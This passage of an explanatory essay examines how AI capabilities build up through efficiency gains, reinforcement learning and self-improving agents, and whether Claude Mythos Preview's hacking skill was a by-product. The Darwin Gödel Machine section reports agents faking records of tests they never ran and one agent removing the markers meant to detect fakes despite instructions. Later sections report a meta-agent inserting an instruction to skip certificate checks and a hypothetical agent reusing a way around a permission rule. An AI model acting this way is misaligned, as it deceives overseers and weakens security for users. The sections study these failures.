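then f(C) is the gain. A gain of 2 means that the new method needs half the computation. The gain is written as a function of C because it may differ between small and large training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues started from a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. The modern activation function, a simple formula inside the network, gave a gain of 1.17. The modern way of encoding word positions gave 1.44. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the network's numbers within a manageable range, gave 1.87. If such gains were independent, the four modern components they studied together should have given a gain of 3.55, but the researchers measured 1.33 when they replaced all four at once.

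The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard type of network before 2017. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The prediction was therefore about 2.7 times too high, as it was for the four components alone. This does not independently confirm the earlier result, because the LSTM comparison includes the same four components. The size of the shortfall also depends on the method. When the researchers compared individual training runs instead of curves fitted to many runs, the combined gain was 2.7 for the four components and 5.9 for the whole transition from the LSTM. The combined gain is below the product with either method, but for the four components the shortfall ranges from modest to severe.

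One possible cause of the shortfall is that two changes repair the same weakness. Suppose each change makes training 1.5 times more efficient when added to the old system on its own. If the changes were independent, together they would make training 2.25 times more efficient, but if the first leaves little for the second to repair, the combined improvement may be only 1.6 times. In Kimi K3's run, the new normalisation left less for the two older mechanisms to repair.

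Changes can also depend on each other. For example, two components might do nothing separately but together reduce the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.6. Removing either one loses the whole benefit, so an ablation measures a 1.6-fold gain for each, and multiplying the two figures gives 2.56, which overstates the pair's combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues suspect a similar effect, which they compare to putting the engine of a 1908 Ford Model T into a modern car. The old engine would probably run worse there than in the Model T because the surrounding parts don't fit it, so the test would exaggerate how much of an improvement the modern engine is.

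If engineers add each change to the old system separately and sum the gains, they will overstate the combined gain when the changes overlap and understate it when the changes depend on each other. If they instead remove each change separately from the finished system and sum the losses, these errors are reversed.

The speedrun avoids this problem but provides little evidence about it. Each record measures how much a new version improves on the previous one, so the factors have to multiply to 31. A change that gave a 2% improvement as the sixtieth record might have given 10% on the original program, or nothing. The 31-fold total is still reliable because contestants measured it against a fixed baseline.

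Two older studies found similar patterns in other kinds of AI. In 2018, Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind combined six published improvements to a program that learns to play Atari video games. The combined program, *Rainbow*, had a median score over 57 games of 223% of a human player's, compared with 164% for the best program with a single improvement. Removing some of the six made little difference to the median. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, from 2022, Liu and colleagues updated an image-recognition network one step at a time until it became ConvNeXt, raising its accuracy from 76.1% to 82.0%. Almost half of the gain came from a modern training procedure, before any change to the network's design, and several later steps added only a tenth of a point each.

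In the speedrun, *Rainbow* and ConvNeXt, the combined changes clearly beat the best single change. The result is less clear for Gundlach and colleagues' four components. Their combined gain of 1.33 is below the 1.87 for the normalisation step alone, but the alternative figure of 2.7 is above it. Gains therefore usually accumulate, but multiplying the results of separate tests will probably give the wrong total.

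### A few large changes or many small ones?

Gundlach and colleagues' other main finding concerns changes whose value grows with the size of the training run. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and fitted a curve to each family:

$$L - L_\infty = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

L is the loss, and L∞ is the part of it that no model can avoid because text is not fully predictable, which they set at 1.9. The exponent α says how fast the rest shrinks as computation grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for computation gives

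$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28},$$

so every tenfold increase in computation nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. In the small experiments, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM. Extrapolated to notable training runs of 2023, even an early Transformer comes out 352 times more efficient. The four smaller components hardly changed the exponent, so their gain stays about the same at any size.

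A second change whose benefit grows with scale is a new rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that the text should grow about as fast as the model. In the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a tenfold increase in computation calls for a model 5.4 times as large under the old rule and 2.8 times as large under the new one. The old rule wastes little computation at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but the waste grows with scale. By 2023, the old rule required about 3.7 times as much computation as the new one to reach the same performance.

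These two innovations make up 88% of the progress from 2012 to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale so that every doubling counts the same. The two together gave about a 1,300-fold improvement, and all the smaller changes together gave a 2.6-fold improvement, which multiply to a total of 3,360-fold.

This is strong evidence against the idea that AI progress comes mostly from small tweaks, but it depends on extrapolating far beyond the scaling experiments, whose Transformers had at most 29 million weights. If the difference between the exponents is off by a quarter in either direction, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, although the two large innovations account for most of it in every case. The figure of 3.7 also assumes that developers followed the two published rules, which is unclear for many models.

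The reconstruction may miss many small changes. An earlier analysis of hundreds of historical models estimated a 22,000-fold total gain, 6.5 times the reconstruction's figure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, an error in their exponents or many unlisted innovations could explain the gap. Even if small changes explained the whole gap, the two large innovations would still account for about 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

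In the speedrun the proportions are reversed, and shallow and moderate ideas produced almost nine tenths of the 31-fold gain on the same scale. The two results are compatible because they cover different periods. The contest began in 2024 with a program that already used a Transformer, and its rules fix the quality the model must reach, so methods that help only in much larger runs give no advantage. The speedrun shows how far people can get by refining a design between major innovations.

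It also suggests that refinement can yield more than a 2.6-fold gain. Some of the 31-fold speed-up comes from better use of the chips, which a measure of computation leaves out. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which used AI systems to estimate the computation behind each record, finds that the savings in time mostly track savings in computation. Contestants tried far more changes than Gundlach and colleagues did, and spent almost two years tuning them for one small model. It is uncertain how much of this would help a large developer.

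Neither study covers the stages where developers make many of their small changes. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets and left out reinforcement learning, written reasoning and harnesses. Their figure of 88% therefore applies to pre-training efficiency and doesn't measure how much of what current systems can do came from large steps.

Their work also shows that a growing lead over a fixed baseline can reflect larger training runs as well as better methods. For example, a company might train a larger model every year using the same method, which is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any size. Its gain over the Transformer would stay at a factor of 2, but its gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, only because LSTMs fall further behind in larger runs.

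### From cheaper training to a stronger model

None of these contests produced a model with new abilities, because the target stayed the same. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy calculated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and that nanochat could beat the same model's score for about $73. Many of the recent savings came from the speedrun. The cost fell 600-fold, but the resulting model is only slightly better than GPT-2, which could do very little by present standards.

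Cheaper training leads to new abilities only if someone spends the savings. A developer who can reach last year's quality at a fraction of the cost can keep the budget the same and train a larger model on more text. On the curve for the modern Transformer, 31 times more effective computation lowers the avoidable part of the loss by 27%. Starting from the speedrun's target of 3.28, that would bring the loss to about 2.90. The speedrun happens to have another track, for a model with 350 million weights, whose target is 2.92. Very roughly, then, all the records of two years would pay for one step up in model size. (The calculation borrows a curve from a different collection of web text, and assumes that the savings hold for the larger model.)

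The effect on long tasks would also be limited. Fogelson and colleagues estimated that halving the errors through scale takes 90 times more computation. If so, a 31-fold saving in computation would cut step errors by about 40% and make the 50% horizon about 1.7 times as long. That could move a system past the threshold on some task that its predecessor almost never finished. But a small improvement in data or post-training that reduces errors directly could have the same effect without a larger model.

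When a developer does use the savings to train a larger model, the origin of a new ability becomes hard to trace. Outsiders see one large training run and may conclude that scale alone produced the ability, although the company could not have afforded an equally strong model without dozens of earlier efficiency improvements. None of the engineers who made those improvements was working on the ability, or even trying to make the model more capable.

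Developers could also misjudge what their own changes will be worth. They usually test a change on a small model first, because large runs cost too much. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change whose value grows with scale may look modest in such a test, and some changes might harm small models but help large ones. A developer who multiplies small-scale results may therefore underestimate changes that work better at scale, and may also overestimate the combined gain from changes that overlap.

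## What happens when a system is updated again and again towards one goal?

Karpathy's autoresearch made hundreds of small changes to a training program and kept the ones that improved a single score. Evolution works similarly, except that its changes are random. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues ran evolution inside a computer, where they could record every step towards a complex ability.

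### Evolving a logic function from nothing

The Avida software holds a population of 3,600 digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves. Copying errors sometimes replace, add or delete an instruction. Organisms that run faster leave more copies, and each new copy replaces another organism. The ancestor had 50 instructions. It needed 15 to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing.

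An organism could speed up by performing any of nine logic functions on binary numbers. The simplest doubled its speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two numbers digit by digit and gives a 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 if both digits are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NANDs in the right arrangement, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

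They then varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations that could earn a reward only for EQU went through an average of 21.5 million programs, compared with 12.2 million for those in the first row. They still failed to evolve EQU, because a program that was halfway there had no advantage over one that had made no progress. The middle row covers 36 different sets of rewards, and EQU evolved at least once under each of them. Evolving EQU therefore required some simpler functions to build on, but no particular one was essential.

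Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population in detail. EQU appeared at the 111th step in the line of descent, where a step is an offspring that differs from its parent. The first organism that could perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation. Yet the function depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, and removing any one of the 35 destroyed the function. Simpler functions also used 22 of those 35. Someone who saw only the last step might therefore attribute the whole ability to one mutation. Removing instructions one at a time from the finished program would make each of the 35 seem responsible for all of it.

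Of the 111 steps on the path, 45 made the organism fitter, 48 made no difference and 18 made it less fit. The step just before EQU disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism with EQU, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. A developer who accepted only changes that raise the score would have rejected those mutations.

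In Avida, many updates clearly created an ability. The ancestor could not perform any logic function, and even the fastest line of descent took 51 steps to reach EQU. But the researchers were aiming at EQU, because they gave it the largest reward. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU did enough damage elsewhere that it would have been harmful without that reward. Avida therefore supports the claims that gains accumulate and that they can add up to a new ability, but not the claim that this happens without anyone aiming at the result.

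### Reinforcement learning and the "aha moment"

A language model already has many abilities before reinforcement learning begins, so a rising score is harder to interpret. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, and applied reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Half the reward depended on whether the final answer was right, which a program could check against a known solution or by running tests. The other half depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers, regardless of what that reasoning said.

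For each question, the training program sampled 16 answers and compared their rewards. Answer i, with reward r, received the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}.$$

The program then made answers with a positive score more likely and answers with a negative score less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the program learns nothing from the question. This method, called GRPO, therefore works only if the model succeeds at least occasionally by itself.

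DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 512 answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), an early commentary, gives 71.0% as the final figure. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on the easier levels had reached 90% to 95% early in training.

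The model's written reasoning also grew much longer, with passages in which the model went back over its work or tried another approach. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. In one solution, an intermediate version of the model wrote "wait" three times, called this an "aha moment" and started the problem again. DeepSeek's researchers had not rewarded such self-checking directly, and they presented it as something the model had developed by itself.

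Other details in their paper suggest a more ordinary explanation for part of the change. At step 8,200, engineers doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The word "wait" became frequent at about the same time, after step 8,000. The new limit may therefore account for some of what looked like a sudden discovery. The researchers also acknowledge that the base model's pre-training data included a large amount of written reasoning, and that some of the web pages in it contained answers from OpenAI's models.

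### Where the self-checking came from

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 questions from MATH. The model wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" without any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero checked itself more often, but the researchers found that more self-checking did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also traced part of the growth in answer length to the training formula. GRPO averages over the tokens in an answer, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives only a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives. Among wrong answers, training therefore favours long ones, even if the extra length doesn't help. When they removed this averaging and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer and accuracy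 did not fall. A detail of the formula can therefore lead a model to write longer answers, which can look like more careful thought.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 models, some of them their own, that had been trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on 500 MATH questions rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 models still almost never wrote "wait". One of the 17, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% but used the word only four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. Similar phrases such as "hold on" did not take its place. The one exception started from a base model whose pre-training data may have included examples of written reasoning.

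Training data, by contrast, introduced the word easily. Developers had fine-tuned 14 models on written reasoning, starting from base models that didn't use "wait", and 13 of the 14 adopted it. In the Olmo 3 family, the 7-billion-weight version wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main pre-training run. The next stage, whose data included written reasoning, raised this to 4.03, and reinforcement learning on the finished base model later raised it from about 5 to nearly 13. So the habit came from the data, and many rounds of reinforcement learning made it more common. The word is only a rough sign of self-checking, since a model can review its work without it. But the results show that large gains in accuracy don't depend on this style of reasoning.

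Some of those gains may also be smaller than they look, because a base model's starting score depends heavily on the format of the question. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five sets of mathematics problems. It averaged 38.2% when given only the question, but 0.0% when the question was in the format DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. A developer who starts training with an unsuitable format may spend the early updates recovering an ability that the model already had and that a different prompt would have revealed.

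### New abilities or better odds?

A fairer comparison gives the base model many attempts at each problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

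$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the problem looks almost impossible in a test with one attempt, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics set, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5%, but reduced the share of problems that the model could solve within 256 attempts. The researchers tried six training algorithms and found only small differences between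 them.

With 256 attempts, the base models could have found some correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. The same pattern appeared in programming tasks, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

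In these experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable, where an ability counts as existing if an older version shows it when given more attempts. It also made some rare successes rarer. Distillation, in which a model trains on written solutions from a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

Better odds on single steps can still make a longer job possible, as in the hundred-step example. If training raises a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step job from 50% to 95%, its success rate on the whole job rises from about one in a thousand to 60%. Giving the old model a thousand attempts would help only if somebody could recognise a successful one, which is easy for a program with good tests and much harder for a business plan. In practice, the trained model can do a job that the old one couldn't, even though it learned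 no new steps.

Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would give models abilities they lacked at the start. Researchers at Nvidia tested this in *ProRL* (2025) by training a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They report that the trained model solved some problems on which the original failed at every attempt, and that the gains were largest on tasks where the original did worst. This is the best evidence that many updates can create an ability rather than merely strengthen one, although repeated failures can't prove that the original lacked the ability. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

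The choice of problems may matter as much as the number of updates. According to *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on many open base models, training fails if the problems are much harder than the base model can explore on its own. The GRPO formula explains why, since a problem the model never solves provides no signal. Training on easier problems first could get around this by helping the model occasionally solve harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this kind of staged training can take a model past the base model's limits. Motwani and colleagues' result with linked mathematics problems fits this explanation. Their model improved far more at chains of five when the chains grew gradually during training. In Avida, rewarding simpler logic functions as intermediate steps similarly made the final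 one reachable.

It is unclear how much of R1-Zero's mathematical ability was new. DeepSeek deliberately trained for that ability by rewarding right answers to mathematics problems. Self-checking is closer to an unplanned result, but the model had already learned it from earlier training data.

### A coding agent that rewrites its own harness

Repeated updates can also change only the harness. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a coding agent that edits its own harness. Each round starts with an agent from an archive of earlier versions. The agent examines what went wrong on a task, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works as a coding agent. The system is more likely to start a round with a high-scoring agent, but it can also pick a weaker one.

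After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of real software problems from the SWE-bench test, up from 20.0% at the start. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might have made, such as adding tools for viewing and editing part of a file, or a routine that produces several solutions and picks one.

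The researchers tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, they removed the archive, so the system always built on its latest version. In the other, the original agent made all the edits, so later edits could not benefit from improvements in coding. Both ended with lower scores than the full system. The archive helped partly because it kept lower-scoring versions that later led to better ones. The best agent's ancestors included versions that scored worse than their parents, much like the harmful mutations that preceded EQU.

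The language model never changed, so it must already have been able to do the individual pieces of work. The new harness made better use of that ability and made success more reliable. People who use the whole agent still benefit, because it solves more tasks. Finding these changes took many rounds, but an engineer who already knew the final design could have installed it in one update, perhaps with the same effect. The gain in coding was also no accident, because the system selected agents by their coding scores.

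Some agents behaved in ways that nobody had planned. They produced fake records of tests they had never run, then treated the invented results as evidence that their code worked. When the researchers set the system to reduce this problem, one agent achieved a perfect score without fixing it. The agent removed the markers that the researchers used to detect fakes, despite instructions not to.

A similar gap can appear without any tampering. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, cites evidence that the scores a system uses to accept updates can rise while an outside measure of correctness falls.

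### Side effects that later versions inherit

Pu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a harmful side effect outlasted its cause. It used Hyperagents, a system with one agent that does tasks and another, the meta-agent, that improves it. The meta-agent can also revise its own method of improvement. The researchers Roesner and Kohno added tasks to the system's benchmark that involved self-signed security certificates, which normally fail the check a program makes before trusting a website. The meta-agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

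The agent could presumably write insecure code all along, so the change was in its tendency to do so. A single update introduced this tendency, and later updates failed to remove it. A benchmark that measures only whether the code completes its task does not reward the system for dropping the instruction.

In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) use an imagined case to show that such a fault matters for later versions when it is saved and reused. Two coding agents find the same way around a permission rule. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again in later work. Developers may then train another model on that work.

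Agents can develop such faults during ordinary use. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues studied four parts of an agent that can change as it learns from its own work: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. They found safety problems with all four, including in agents built on leading models of the time. Agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories of earlier tasks, and could introduce security flaws when they made and reused their own tools. The researchers called this "misevolution". Here too, the evidence is more about tendencies and mistakes than new abilities.

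Such studies do not necessarily show that many updates are needed. Gong and colleagues note that a single round of fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly. To establish that harm has accumulated, researchers need to test the versions in between, because they can't tell from the last version alone whether the harm came all at once or grew with each update.

Researchers also have to separate inheritance from repeated exposure. If ten successive versions have the same fault, each may have inherited it from its predecessor or learned it anew from the same faulty benchmark. The certificate experiment could distinguish between the two because its later rounds used clean tasks. The successors still skipped the check in those rounds, even though they had no certificates to work around.

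## Was Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability a by-product of general improvement?

The Avida and R1-Zero researchers published what they had rewarded, so readers can check which abilities they were aiming at. Companies rarely publish this for their strongest models. The best-known claim of an unplanned capability is about one of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. It could break into software far more reliably than the company's earlier models, and largely for that reason Anthropic did not release it to the public and offered it only to organisations that maintain important software.

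In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the model's hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and argued that the improvements that helped it repair software flaws also helped it exploit them. If they are right, the model gained a dangerous ability while its developers were trying to make it more useful.

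### What the model could do that its predecessors could not

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits are separate skills, and Mythos Preview's lead is much clearer in exploit development.

Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects, giving each model one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. It grades the worst crash a model causes on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2, a little over twice as many as either earlier model, and a handful in tiers 3 and 4. It also took full control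 of ten programs, all of which had the latest security fixes.

Another test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied Mythos Preview, almost every success relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test.

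University researchers published harder tests in the following weeks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two of them. In ExploitBench, models try to attack 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of software, and models have two hours for each. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both tests, and the researchers who made ExploitBench checked the results on that test.

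| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Full control, about 7,000 entry points | 0 | 10 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Full control, ExploitBench (41 flaws) | 0 | 21 |
| Successful exploits, ExploitGym (898 flaws) | 15 | 157 |

Mythos Preview often succeeded on Firefox and ExploitGym, where Opus 4.6 succeeded only occasionally. ExploitBench comes closer to showing a new ability, because no other model took full control even once in the standard harness. One other model did so for two of the 41 flaws, but only with its own private harness.

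It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found that 21 large organisations recorded more serious vulnerabilities after the announcement, reaching 262% above the 2025 baseline in May 2026. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

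Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new vulnerabilities in 5% of projects with one attempt at each and in over 33% with thirty. Since this earlier model could already find new vulnerabilities, especially when given more attempts, exploit development is the ability that most needs explaining.

### Three complete attacks in ten attempts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could carry out a whole attack. In its test "The Last Ones", a model tries to take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours, according to AISI. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it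 did in three of its ten attempts. Both models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In the p^n model, the rise from an average of 16 steps to 22 corresponds to a gain of about two percentage points in step accuracy, which would roughly double the rate of complete attacks. The calculation assumes that step accuracy is constant and that the AI never recovers from an error. On those assumptions, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a step accuracy of about 95.4%, so it should finish 22% of its attempts. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies 97.6%, so it should finish 46%.

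Both models finished less often than this calculation predicts. The difference could be chance, but attempts may also tend to stop at a few hard steps. Mythos Preview's results fit the second explanation. Its ten attempts covered about 220 steps, and the three complete ones account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only about two more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the rise in the average came from the three attempts that got past where the others stopped, then finished.

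Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If both models were equally likely to finish, all three successes would still go to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The range also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attack begins with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

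In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later. It finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, which the earlier version had never done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. So whatever produced this level of ability was not unique to Anthropic.

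### Where else could the ability have come from?

Better tools are the easiest alternative explanation to test, and they explain little of the difference. Carlini and colleagues used the same simple harness as in their earlier searches for vulnerabilities. ExploitBench gave every model an identical harness, and ExploitGym ran both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in Claude Code with the same instructions. Learning to use the same tools better would count as a change in the model.

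Alternatively, the ability may have been growing steadily and only become visible on harder tests. Several older security tests could no longer separate strong models, whose scores were close to the maximum. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some early comparisons had found the two models roughly equal, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview.

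Harder tests therefore made an existing lead easier to see. But even if a model were exactly on the trend, we still wouldn't know where its ability came from. Scores could rise just as smoothly if companies had been adding a little more security training to each model as they could through general improvement.

Mythos Preview may also be a much larger model. Soon after the announcement, the AI researcher Beren Millidge guessed on his blog that it has more than 10 trillion weights. The training section of Mythos Preview's system card mentions web text, other datasets, text generated by other models and "substantial post-training", but gives neither the model's size nor a list of training tasks.

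According to the same system card, Anthropic combined hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks into a single score and found that its models had been improving faster in the period leading up to Mythos Preview. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the company divided the two periods. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers. It didn't publish the details but gave outside reviewers more information. Anthropic was investigating whether AI had sped up the company's research, so its explanation covers general ability and doesn't identify which advances helped with hacking.

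### The case for direct training

Millidge doubts that Mythos Preview's size explains its hacking ability. He suspects that it was Anthropic's first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattack and defence. He gives several reasons, though he calls his argument highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

Hacking suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because devising an attack is much harder than checking whether it worked, which a program can do, and there is plenty of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic already had systems for training models on programming tasks, and its safety tests had given it experience with simulated attacks that it could turn into training exercises. Strong programming skills would have given the model the occasional early successes that reinforcement learning needs. Millidge also notes that the model's scores showed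 a huge gain in security, a substantial gain in programming and smaller gains in most other areas. In his experience, such a spike in one skill usually comes from targeted training.

The pattern of scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because either general improvement or targeted training could produce it. An exploit usually requires many correct decisions in a row, so a moderate gain in general skill could produce a very large gain on exploit tests. The table above is consistent with this. The success rate on CyberGym, where the model only has to reproduce a flaw from a description, rose from 67% to 83%, while the number of working Firefox exploits rose from 2 to 181.

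Millidge also predicted that open models could probably match Mythos Preview within about a year if they had similar training on security tasks. Matching it this way would show that such training can produce the ability without a larger model, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic had used such training.

His conjecture conflicts with the statement by Carlini and colleagues, who were in a much better position to know. But their word "explicitly" is open to interpretation. Anthropic says that in 2025 it assigned a small research team to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities and at testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. Anthropic had described Claude's earlier security skills as by-products too, and said it no longer wanted to rely on general progress alone.

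If training tasks from that project went into Mythos Preview, the April statement could still be true in a narrow sense, because nobody would have trained the model to write exploits. But its training would have included finding flaws, which is often the first step in an attack. An informed colleague could easily have foreseen that this training would also make the model better at attacking software. The exploit ability would then be an unwanted side effect of security training rather than a by-product of general improvement.

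### What Anthropic's later models suggest

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, offers a rough comparison. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes its security skills to general improvement. Opus 5 is comparable to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on many general evaluations and better on some. Quartz (2026) reported that in Anthropic's test on open-source projects, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But Opus 5 produced working exploits in only 4 cases, while Mythos 5 did so in 13.

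These results support Anthropic's claim for only one of the two skills, finding flaws. Opus 5 also did better on security tests than Opus 4.8, and according to Quartz, Anthropic had withheld security training from both. If so, general improvement raised security skills enough to bring Opus 5 close to the company's best model at finding flaws, but not enough to match it at developing exploits.

SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic described this gap as deliberate, because it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the April claim. If Opus 5 is weaker because it lacked such training, Mythos 5 presumably had some. Yet the *System Card* (2026) rates Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview on security tests. Either Mythos Preview also had some offensive training, or it reached nearly the same level without any. If it had none, some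 other difference, perhaps model size, must also help explain why Opus 5 lags behind.

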